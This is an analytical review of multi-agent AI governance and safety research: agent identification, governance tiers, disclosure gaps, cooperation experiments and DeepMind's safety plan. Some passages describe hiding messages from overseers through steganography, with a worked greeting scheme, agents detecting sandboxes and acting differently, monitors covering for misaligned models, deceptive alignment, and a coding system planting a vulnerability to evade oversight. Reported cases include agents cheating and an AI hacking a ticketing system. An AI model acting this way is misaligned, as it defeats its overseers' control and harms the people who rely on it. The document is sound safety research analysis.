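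An agent might carry no ID. Commercial platforms can issue IDs to the agents they run, but people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. Sellers could refuse to deal with such agents, which would shut out small developers and hobbyists or push them onto a large company's platform. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a service that made security certificates for websites free and automatic. According to Reid and colleagues, nobody has built an equivalent for agents, and no single party has the standing or the funding model to do so. Until somebody does, limiting the size or number of an unidentified agent's transactions would be fairer than outlawing them, as Google DeepMind's team has suggested governments could.

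When the buyer discovers the mistake, it cancels the agent's credentials so that the agent can't order anything else. But it is hard to notify everyone who might still accept them. A marketplace can notify its own members, but on the open web there may be no central provider in contact with every seller. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the danger. For example, a cancelled agent can misuse one-hour credentials for an hour at most. But they are poorly suited to long-running agents, because the issuer has to keep replacing them. The buyer must also stop any agents that this one created, and can use the list of related agents to find them.

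Revocation doesn't bring back the money or the hardware. A cooling-off period would have let the manager cancel before the seller shipped. Sellers may resist cooling-off periods because they make demand harder to predict, and buyers who can easily undo a purchase have less reason to supervise their agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests treating rollbacks like insurance, with premiums or a deductible for those who use them. Even with a perfect trace, the marketplace's dispute process would have to decide whether the seller was entitled to rely on an out-of-date certificate.

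### What an organization can control at each tier

How much of this a company can arrange itself depends on where its agents operate. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum rules that bind any two interacting agents.

| Tier | What binds the agents | What the organization controls | What it can't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organization runs them all | Every agent's permissions, logs, testing and shutdown | Some properties of the models it buys |
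| Federated governance | Several organizations accept shared rules | Its own agents, and whether to accept the rules | Other members' agents and internal records |
| Open environments | Only standards that participants choose to adopt | Its own agent's tools, spending and choice of partners | Who else takes part, and whether anyone can stop them |

The hardware purchase belongs to the federated tier because both companies had accepted the marketplace's terms. If two departments of one company had made the deal, that company could have read both logs and reversed the order. If the agents had met on the open web, the companies would have had no marketplace to appeal to.

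Organizations can misjudge which tier they are in. A company may assume its customer-service agent will talk to people, but a customer can send an agent instead. A trading partner can also draw an agent out of a governed marketplace by sending it a link to an outside service. The advice for federated systems is therefore to let agents connect only to approved services and to treat links from other parties as information, not instructions.

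Full control doesn't prevent every failure. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a chat and a file system, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked a Claude model to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent more than eight hours each searching for it. A label showing which agent had created the file and on what evidence would have made the mistake easier to spot. Reid and colleagues think several such controls would have helped, but none would have fully solved the problem.

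They see two strategies for open environments. A company can give its agent a narrow task and few tools, so that even a hostile partner can't make it do much damage. Or it can deploy a general-purpose agent and rely on voluntary identity and reputation systems, which are still immature. For most companies, the narrow agent currently looks like the better choice, though it gives up much of what makes agents useful.

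The framework sorts problems and hasn't itself been tested. It draws on published research and consultations with ten people from industry, who were mostly seeing simpler systems than the ones it anticipates. In mid-2026, few organizations were deliberately connecting agents across business functions, and organizations with public-facing agents restricted them tightly. Much of the evidence about the open tier comes from simulations, security demonstrations and unusual sites like Moltbook.

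### What agents disclose today

The best evidence of how far practice lags behind these proposals comes from the AI Agent Index, a public database of agents and their safety features. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do and little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents in more depth, looking for 45 pieces of information about each as of December 31, 2025, and found a similar pattern.

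Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety and evaluation, which made 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of those entries (56%). That share was highest for business software (66%) and lowest for chat products (44%). Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it. Four agents had no documented way for a user to stop them.

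The results on identification bear most directly on GovAI's proposals:

- For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.
- Seven published stable technical details that let a website recognize them.
- Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.
- One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests so that a website could verify where they came from.

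Even ChatGPT Agent's signature falls short of an agent ID. According to Staufer and colleagues, it confirms that a request came from that product but doesn't identify which instance sent it or on whose behalf.

These figures measure documentation, and the researchers didn't test the agents. Only four developers sent substantive comments, and some products have probably changed since. The gaps still matter because a counterparty can't rely on a safeguard it has no way to learn about.

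Some developers also have a commercial reason to avoid identification, since a website can block an agent it recognizes. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for someone works just like a human assistant, and so may ignore a site's instructions to automated visitors. Chan and colleagues had expected service providers to encourage IDs by giving better access to agents that carry them. The dispute suggests that this incentive works only if websites want agents to visit.

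*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggested that agents might use agent channels because these would be simpler for them than websites built for people. It warned that this advantage might not last. All five browser agents in the index already navigate ordinary pages by clicking and typing.

### Which parts exist

Communication protocols have spread furthest. Twenty of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. Only six, all business platforms, supported Agent2Agent. Neither protocol by itself establishes who is accountable for an agent.

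Agent identification is most advanced in payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards. Reid and colleagues report that the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can each see that an agent made the purchase on the cardholder's behalf, and that Visa and Stripe have launched similar systems. Card networks were a natural place to start because they already verify customers, handle disputes and reverse fraudulent charges. Nothing comparable exists for leaks of confidential data or malicious messages, so they are harder to put right than a bad purchase.

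Other parts are at an earlier stage. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires companies to log the full chain of an agent's actions. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype of a public registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific research. Each record gives the system's name and type, the model and version it runs on, its human operator and its published work. A journal could ask for the system's registry number when a paper is submitted. Researchers are also building shared environments where different organizations can test their agents together, some under the British agency ARIA's Scaling Trust program.

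The technical standards for checking an unfamiliar agent's credentials are mature, but open environments lack an issuer that enough people trust. Vendors may also adopt incompatible identity systems, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names the standardization of agent protocols as a key challenge. The tools for stopping harm are less developed. If a compromised tool spread through several marketplaces, no single operator could halt it, and Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought the operators together to plan a response. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that shut down other people's business to contain the damage.

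### Who would build the rest

The Cooperative AI Foundation's post *Cooperative AI and Governance* named agent IDs and traceability as preconditions for governing multi-agent systems. In August 2025, two of the foundation's staff, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), followed with *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, which proposes ship tracking as a model. Ships broadcast their position, speed and ownership, and the essay calls for unique IDs, registries and central incident reporting to make agents similarly visible. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat more workable than it is, because ships are large, expensive and hard to copy, and crews that want to hide can still switch off their transponders.

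A year later the foundation published a fuller program, which grew out of a workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, dated September 2, 2026, sets out its five areas for action:

- *Identify*: develop standard agent IDs, model registries and ways to attribute actions.
- *Evaluate*: test how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude or come into conflict.
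- *Monitor*: watch systems continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which agents act.
- *Report*: set up ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- *Incentivise*: use liability, insurance and procurement standards to reward responsible behaviour.

Forty experts took part in the workshop, according to *When AI Agents Meet*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of a follow-up seminar. Seminar participants were to discuss which organizations should carry out each action. The five headings give little guidance on this.

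Existing incident databases mostly record failures that are already public. Reid and colleagues point out that companies discover many of the subtler failures internally and have reputational reasons to keep them quiet. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests confidential reporting, as in aviation, and letting agents report on one another. Agents could provide information that no developer sees, but they could also overwhelm investigators with convincing false reports, so a reporting system might need some form of identity check to work.

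Incentives are probably the most urgent of the five areas, because the dispute over Comet shows that a developer can lose business by making its agent identifiable. Liability rules and insurance could counter this, but both need courts or insurers to work out who caused a loss, which is difficult without the IDs and logs they are supposed to encourage. Procurement avoids this problem because a large buyer can refuse agents that lack IDs or usable logs before there is a new law or a history of claims. However, this would have little effect on the agents that individuals run for themselves.

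## What university groups chose to study

Several university groups study whether agents tend to cooperate, collude or attack one another. Agent IDs and logs can show which agent did something, but not these tendencies. Vincent Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon works out when rational agents would cooperate. Christian Schroeder de Witt's group at Oxford studies how attackers could exploit the links between agents, and Zhijing Jin's group at Toronto tests how language models behave in social dilemmas. All three have received money from the Cooperative AI Foundation, so they are less independent of the programs described above than their university affiliations suggest.

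### When one agent can simulate another

Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) studies how game theory changes when the players are AI systems. One difference is that somebody with a copy of an AI agent can run it in advance to see what it will do. In the program games described earlier, both players can read each other's code without reducing their payoffs. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied games in which only one player can simulate the other, and doing so reduces that player's payoff.

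In their example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble could instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Bobble has shared some of the AI's code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see which instructions it has. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

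| Alice's choice | The AI cooperates | The AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate it, then trust it only if it will cooperate | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the option to simulate Bobble (the third row), Alice walks out, because Bobble would gain by stealing from anyone who trusted it. If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could then save $7,000 by not simulating. But if she stopped, Bobble would start stealing. Both therefore randomize in the equilibrium that uses simulation.

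Let *d* be the probability that Bobble defects and *t* the probability that Alice trusts blindly. Alice must expect the same from trusting blindly as from simulating, and Bobble the same from cooperating as from defecting:

*25 − 125d = 18 − 25d, so d = 0.07*

*25 = 150t, so t = 1/6*

Bobble steals 7% of the time, and Alice simulates five times out of six. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, but both would get nothing if Alice walked out.

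Making simulation cheaper makes Bobble more honest, but it doesn't change how often Alice simulates, because her rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. At a cost of $1,000, Bobble would steal only 1% of the time, while at any cost above $20,000 Alice would do better to walk out. The original bad equilibrium also remains, because if Alice expects Bobble to defect nearly every time, a simulation isn't worth paying for.

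Kovařík and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust of the player who can be simulated, and simulation takes few enough resources, then simulation creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to any they had before, apart from some cases involving ties. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. Suppose two people could each earn 100 from a joint business, and one of them would then keep her share in a password-protected account. If her partner can simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money, so she turns down the business and both are worse off. In games of pure conflict, only the simulator can benefit.

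The guarantee is also only as good as the simulation. Bobble might share one version of the code and deploy another. Or the AI might recognize the sandbox, cooperate there and steal afterwards, in which case Alice would have paid $7,000 for false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues say that keeping an AI from telling the difference may get harder as AI becomes more capable. This seems to me the main

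 obstacle to using the result in practice, since the agents most worth checking are the ones most likely to notice the check.

### Why protecting each agent may not protect the network

Schroeder de Witt, who leads the Oxford Witt Lab, worked on learning agents before turning to security and was the first postdoctoral researcher at Oxford's Foerster Lab for AI Research. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) outline a field that studies threats that emerge or grow when agents interact. They call security "non-compositional" and say that combining safe agents doesn't guarantee a safe system, which other researchers dispute.

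Agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. Suppose a manufacturer lets one agent read its confidential sales figures but not contact outsiders, and lets another email outsiders but not open the figures. The first agent writes a summary for the second, which has no indication that the summary is confidential and pastes it into a message to a supplier. The figures have leaked even though both agents kept to their permissions, and testing either one alone would have revealed no problem.

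The manufacturer could attach a label to the figures that stays with them as they pass from agent to agent. This is easier in conventional software, where programs exchange data in fixed formats. Language-model agents summarize and reword what they receive, so they can pass on the information without its label. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list tracking where information came from among the field's open problems, along with monitoring, containment and identifying who was responsible for an attack. They note that established methods for securing distributed systems weren't designed for agents that communicate in ordinary language.

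Reading every message may not be enough either, because steganography can hide a message inside an innocent-looking one. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* page credits Schroeder de Witt with solving the 25-year-old problem of perfectly secure steganography. Steganography is perfectly secure if messages with hidden content have exactly the same probabilities as messages without it, so no statistical test can tell them apart.

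Suppose a sales agent opens each message with one of four greetings, chosen at random with equal probability. If it shares a secret random key with a rival's agent, it can combine two bits of a hidden message with two bits of the key and use the result to pick the greeting. As long as it uses each part of the key only once, all four greetings remain equally likely. The rival's agent can recover the hidden bits, but an overseer can't tell the greetings from an honest agent's. Ten greetings carry 20 bits, enough to specify any whole-dollar price up to about $1 million. Real text is harder to use because its words aren't equally likely.

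An overseer who can't detect such a channel may still be able to close it, in this case by replacing every greeting with the same one. But rewriting whole messages could remove details the agents need, an example of the trade-off between security and usefulness that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues emphasize. The agents also need a shared key and a reason to collude. In the paper's opening illustration, both agents contain hidden backdoors that testing missed, so they were unsafe from the start. This differs from safe agents forming an unsafe group, although the paper uses "non-compositional" to cover both.

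Schroeder de Witt and colleagues focus on threats that few people have yet seen in practice, so that designers can prepare while agent systems are still changing. As a result, their list gives little indication of which threats are likely. It is also very broad, and includes phishing attacks on an agent's developer. A company with a limited security budget would therefore have to set its own priorities.

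### Fishing, taxes and elections among language models

Jin's group studies actual models instead of ideal agents or worst-case attackers. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, the shared-resource test mentioned earlier, in which five copies of a model share a lake and fish it for 12 simulated months. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but it collapses if it falls below five tons.

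Five agents can each take 10 tons a month forever. If each takes 12, the lake recovers to only 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and they empty it in the third. Together they get 160 tons, compared with 600 in a year of taking 10 tons each per month. Even a selfish agent therefore has a reason to hold back if it expects the others to.

Most of the 15 models never kept the resource going for the full year, and many exhausted it in the first month. Adding a newcomer told to care only about its own profit lowered the success rate of GPT-4o, the best model, from 53.3% to 33.3%. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%.

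These models are now outdated, and it is also unclear what the experiment measures. Survival improved when the researchers told agents how much everyone could take before stocks fell. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording, which includes the sustainable limit, so agents did not have to calculate it. The hint also invited them to think about the group. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to an inability to work out long-term effects, so a low score in GovSim may reflect poor planning more than selfishness.

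The group next used SanctSim to test whether models would pay to enforce cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each of seven agents 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. Contributions to a common pool grew by 60%, and the pool's members split the result equally. If all seven joined the same pool, each token contributed would add 1.6 to the agents' combined total but return only 0.23 to its contributor. Agents could choose a group with no sanctions or one whose members could reward and punish one another. A reward cost the giver one token and gave the recipient one, while a punishment cost one and took away three.

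The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier study. Free riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near 0 by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.57 | 29.5% | 0.88 |
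| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it. The evidence that it undermines cooperation is mixed. Contributions from o3-mini rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.28 tokens at the lowest setting to 12.57 at the highest, although its earnings fell. The highest setting and o1-preview had only one run each. Reasoning models also differ from ordinary models in many other aspects of their training.

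*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elected leaders to GovSim. Each round, agents voted among candidates who proposed fishing policies. Groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more in total and survived more than twice as long as groups with no leader.

The detailed results give weaker support for elections. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, the average total catch was 118 with no leader and 179 with an elected one. But it was 221 with a permanent leader whose instructions favoured the group, and 101 with a permanent leader whose instructions were to outdo the others. Elections mainly protected groups from getting stuck with a bad leader. None of the leaderless GPT-4o groups survived to the end, though the same model had succeeded in about half of the original runs. The new version had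 more agents and made the fish regrow at an unpredictable rate, so the survival rate in one version is a poor guide to the rate in another.

### What newer models do

Newer models don't fit the pattern in SanctSim. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Conitzer's and Jin's groups, found that without a mechanism, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected. So did the models that weren't using extended reasoning, except GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

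The researchers told every agent to maximize its own points. Defecting does that in a prisoner's dilemma played once, so the result may show that newer models follow instructions better, not that they are more selfish. SanctSim's prompts didn't give the agents a goal.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports much more variety in how 25 models played 38 games, mostly over several rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%, GPT-5.4 48.4% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play once. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability.

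Cooperation rates also changed between model versions. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations, while OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%. The OpenAI figures exaggerate the company's change, since the much larger GPT-5.4 cooperated at close to the original rate. Even so, a business that upgraded its agent could greatly change how that agent negotiates with others.

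Repetition explains some of the difference from CoopEval's one-off games, but not why Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth and last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through round nine and never in round ten. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. Which explanation is right would matter a good deal to a user who wants a reliable partner, but it can't be determined from a ten-round game.

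Newer reasoning models also respond to how others treat them. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 averaged a cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. This is closer to sensible reciprocity than to o1-mini's free riding. Even these newer models are at least a generation behind the leading ones of late 2026.

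### Which assumptions language models break

Game theorists usually assume that a player has a fixed goal and chooses the best way to reach it. A language model's goal depends heavily on its prompt, and the model may not act on its own analysis. In CoopEval, GPT-4o sometimes recognized that one action was always better but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Newer models made fewer such mistakes and mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, so the theory describes them better.

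In their theory of simulation, Kovařík and colleagues assumed that a simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do, including the outcome of any random choice. But language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so one run in Alice's sandbox would be only a sample. More runs would take more computing power, and none would show how the AI would respond to a message it received later. Simulation was still worth studying because companies can copy and rerun a model far more easily than they could predict a person.

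Security researchers need to assume much less about how agents behave. An attack works whether or not the agents are rational, and a changeable personality doesn't make an agent safer. But language models undermine the assumptions behind older defences, such as fixed message formats and a clear line between trusted components and attackers. An agent that a company trusts can read a malicious web page and start following an attacker's instructions.

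The social experiments rest on the assumption that behaviour in a game reveals a lasting tendency. Affonso's results are evidence against this, as is the effect of telling agents to maximize their points. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents that share an energy supply, argues for specifying the environment in such tests instead of treating cooperation as a stable property of a model. GovSim also used copies of one model with equal rights, whereas real agents will differ in ability and authority. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) makes the rights unequal by letting one agent seize everything left in the pool.

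The experiments are most useful to developers as tests to repeat with each new model and set of rules. The theorems don't go out of date the way experimental results do, but developers first have to check that a theorem's assumptions hold. CoopEval combines the two approaches by testing its theorem's four mechanisms on real models.

### Where students are heading

The Institute for Decentralized AI, which has people in Oxford, Stanford and Austin, takes a more practical approach to the security group's concerns. Samuele Marro founded it as a fellow of the Cosmos Institute, which announced the launch in *New Decentralized AI Project and Philosophy x Entrepreneurship Series (Sept 2025)*. The institute calls an AI system "decentralized" when different parties hold its data, computing power, governance, oversight or benefits. Its launch post, *Come to Oxford/Stanford to Work on Decentralized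 AI Security*, argues that decentralization would prevent a few companies or governments from controlling AI. It also argues that agents on the internet already form a decentralized network, whose many owners have little reason to hand oversight to a central body.

If so, monitoring has to work without a central monitor. The institute's *Call for Funded Academic Visitors at Oxford and Stanford* lists research on ways for agents to establish trust, methods for detecting unusual behaviour across many organizations' systems, and tools that help people oversee the results. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, a separate project for ARIA's Scaling Trust program, Marro and two colleagues studied whether agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own contracts.

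The Cooperative AI Foundation's 14 doctoral fellows for 2026 are a rougher guide, since their projects reflect the foundation's interests as well as the students'. The foundation chose them from 240 applicants, 35% more than the year before. According to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, one fellow will look inside models for the circuits that let agents coordinate covertly, and another will plant decoy agents to find out whether others try to collude with them. Matīss Apinis studies whether models cooperate "acausally", meaning without communicating, because each expects the other to reason as it does.

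At least four of the 14 fellows work on how AI could help people deliberate, reach a consensus or resolve disagreements about values, which isn't the main subject of any of the three university groups above. One fellow, Alistair Letcher, considers aligning AI with humanity less pressing than aligning the owners of AI with everyone else. Akash Agrawal is studying when individually safe agents that serve different principals form a safe system, a question that the Oxford group's examples leave open.

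## The case for making each model safe first

Most AI safety research is still about individual models. The people who do it can reasonably think that questions like Agrawal's should wait, but few have argued this at length. Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025, which set aside most risks from interaction, gives the fullest account. Other arguments are implicit in what companies do, but nobody seems to have set them out in full.

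### Google DeepMind's plan of April 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent AI from causing harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. It groups the risks into four areas.

| Area | What happens | Example | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI cause harm against the developer's wishes | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure | Main focus |
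| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm the developer didn't intend | An AI gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Main focus |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without knowing it | An AI running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance | Out of scope |
| Structural risks | People, organizations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities | Out of scope |

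Misalignment has a practical advantage as a research subject because researchers can in principle detect it for a given input by examining the model alone. The plan defines it as a problem whose cause lies in the model or its training. For misuse, mistakes and structural risks, researchers also have to study the setting in which people use the model. For example, if a model tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral and has no information about the funeral, that is a mistake, because examining the model would not have revealed the problem. Shah and colleagues say they don't know whether examining the model will work well enough in practice.

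They leave out structural risks partly because each tends to need its own remedy, and partly because those remedies often involve new norms or institutions, which are hard for an AI developer to supply. They also say these harms develop slowly enough that, in principle, people have plenty of time to counteract them. In the meantime, better alignment methods would help governments, which can't usefully impose a standard that developers don't know how to train models to meet.

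The point about time doesn't hold for every structural risk. The flash crash of 2010 seems to fit the plan's definition, since changing one firm's trading algorithm might well not have prevented it, but it took only 15 minutes. The plan's own examples are mostly slower, such as people losing their sense of achievement as AI does more of their work. None involves agents that collude or crash a market.

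Shah and colleagues do address one problem that arises when AI systems interact. They want AI monitors to watch other AI systems, and they warn that a misaligned monitor might deliberately fail to report what it detects. They call this collusion but treat it as part of the misalignment problem.

The plan addresses what a developer's technical staff should do first, not what the whole field should do, so it shouldn't be read as hostile to multi-agent research. Its 30 authors include Allan Dafoe, who led the 2020 agenda for cooperative AI, and Sébastien Krier, who co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* with Tomašev and colleagues eight months after the plan. The plan also describes governance as at least as important as the technical work.

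### The company's position in 2026

The April plan took as its benchmark a single system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. By June 2026, Google DeepMind was saying that it had spent a decade on individual models and that interactions between agents were becoming too complex for existing approaches to safety. Rohin Shah, the plan's first author, told Heaven that multi-agent safety wasn't really a field yet and that the company would like it to be one. In September, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) took a view close to the patchwork AGI hypothesis in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute.

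These statements add multi-agent safety to the company's concerns but don't rank it above misuse or misalignment. Shah said the joint $10 million funding call was meant to start research outside technology companies, because academics can look further ahead and do work that isn't "top of mind" at industry labs. Heaven noted that the sum was tiny compared with the budgets of Google DeepMind's own research teams. Although some of its staff study interaction, the company still seems to see the subject largely as work for others.

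Shah thought the risks would become a real concern in a few more months, once agents were numerous enough across the economy. But applicants were to hear the outcome in autumn 2026, and their projects will last one or two years. If Shah is right, most results will come after the risks have become a real concern.

### When one company runs every agent

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners concede in their funding call that most current multi-agent systems are teams run by a single principal. When that principal is a company, it can choose the models, limit each agent's access and read the messages between agents. This arrangement suits the part of the April plan in which Shah and colleagues would treat a model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access, logging its actions and having a monitor that uses little compute refer suspicious cases to a more capable one. A company that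 can do this for one agent could presumably do it for ten. No lab seems to have published this argument in full, so it has to be inferred from how companies test and monitor their products.

Multi-agent researchers reply that controlling every agent doesn't remove the conditions that make failures likely. Reid and colleagues list several such conditions for systems that one organization governs, but add that a system can have several of them and still work well. A stronger reply is that agents with different principals already share resources. *Worse Together* (2026) gives examples from software, where different users' agents share computing clusters and the queues through which new code is added to a project. Several people's agents can also add items to one DoorDash order. The paper's experiments suggest that giving each user a separate agent can create coordination problems. A lead agent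 might resolve some of them, but unplanned systems may not have one.

Companies could help settle this by publishing how much of their agents' work involves agents they don't control, and what share of serious incidents comes from that work. If both figures are low, it makes sense to deal with the single-company case first. If a small share of the work produces a large share of the incidents, researchers can't judge where the danger is by looking at which arrangement is most common.

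### Whether an aligned agent would refuse to collude or fight

An agent with good values should turn down a price-fixing deal and look for a way out of an escalating dispute. If so, aligning each model well will also prevent much collusion and conflict. According to one comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, proper controls on deployed systems could similarly mitigate the problem of agents coordinating cyberattacks.

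Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk took this argument seriously, because it could make their own work redundant. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni set out two conditions that must both hold for such work to be useful:

- Advanced AIs won't always avoid costly conflict by themselves. This would be false under what Dafoe has called the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with one another.
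- Either alignment isn't enough to prevent conflicts that the AIs' overseers would reject on reflection, or it is possible to reduce conflict even where alignment has failed.

Clifton and colleagues describe several ways in which aligned AIs could still fight. Developers might commit early to designs that can't make credible promises or safely reveal private information. An AI might unintentionally corrupt its overseers' preferences, or a catastrophe might leave overseers unable to correct an AI that had misunderstood them. These cases show only that alignment might not be enough to prevent conflict. Clifton and colleagues expect people to disagree mostly about how likely and how large such conflicts are.

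A simpler objection, familiar from the prisoner's dilemma, is that agents loyal to different principals will continue those principals' disputes. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, a forum post, argues that agents would act on these disputes too quickly for existing human procedures to resolve them. *Position: Solipsistic Superintelligence Is Unlikely to Be Cooperative* (2026) argues that other agents adapt to a new system once it is released, so the conditions under which its developers tested it no longer apply. This challenges the idea that researchers can assess alignment from the model alone, although Shah and colleagues made that claim only for specific inputs.

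The case for aligning each model is stronger for some failures than others. An agent can recognize an offer to fix prices and refuse it. But pricing agents can also learn to keep prices high without communicating, and then there is no offer to refuse. Alignment also wouldn't have helped the two models in Hammond's driving experiment, since each was already following its own traffic rules.

Experiments on current agents reveal little about the behavior of well-aligned ones. In a Google DeepMind experiment, 14% of 100 agents cheated despite instructions not to, and about a quarter of the group reported the cheating, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026). Supporters of single-model work can answer that the agents that cheated weren't aligned. A fairer test would take agents that reliably refuse explicit offers to collude and put them in a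 market where they could keep prices high without communicating. If prices stayed competitive across several generations of models, that would be good evidence that aligning each model also prevents collusion.

### A misaligned model needs no accomplices

A model with bad goals can do great harm by itself. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken. Shah and colleagues are most concerned about "deceptive alignment", in which an AI pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't share, and deliberately takes power from people to achieve it.

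In one of their scenarios, developers reward a coding system for each change they put into use. The system learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code. Once the developers trust it, they give it more permissions and watch it less. It then plants a vulnerability that lets it release code without oversight. No other AI is involved, and market rules or agent IDs would do little to stop the system.

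Shah and colleagues were unsure how likely this is. They thought models would very likely develop the necessary planning ability, and flawed rewards were common and hard to avoid. But they rated the remaining step, in which training gives a model harmful long-term goals, as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. They had seen models learn unintended goals, but not long-term ones.

Hammond and colleagues can accept all this, since they claim only that interaction adds further risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies instead that research on conflict may be useful precisely when alignment fails. Clifton and colleagues suggest that fairly crude changes to training data, made before a model learns to fake good behaviour, might keep it from becoming spiteful. Nobody yet knows whether that would work, but if it did, a misaligned AI might be less likely to start or prolong a catastrophic conflict.

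The two kinds of research also overlap where one AI monitors another. Red teams could measure how often a monitor covers for a misaligned model, and whether it does so more often when both are copies of the same model. If monitors that pass individual tests also report reliably on their copies, developers will need less separate research on collusion, at least inside their own systems.

### What companies will fix anyway

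A company loses money when its agents duplicate work or wait for one another, so it has good reason to fix these problems without help from charities. No critic seems to have made this case against multi-agent safety in full. Shah and colleagues come closest in their discussion of mistakes, which they set aside partly because so many people are already working to make AI more capable. They count some coordination failures as mistakes. When a system divides a task into many nested parts, whatever handles one part may not know the goals and constraints of the whole. They compare this to the Challenger disaster, in which senior managers didn't take engineers' concerns seriously enough.

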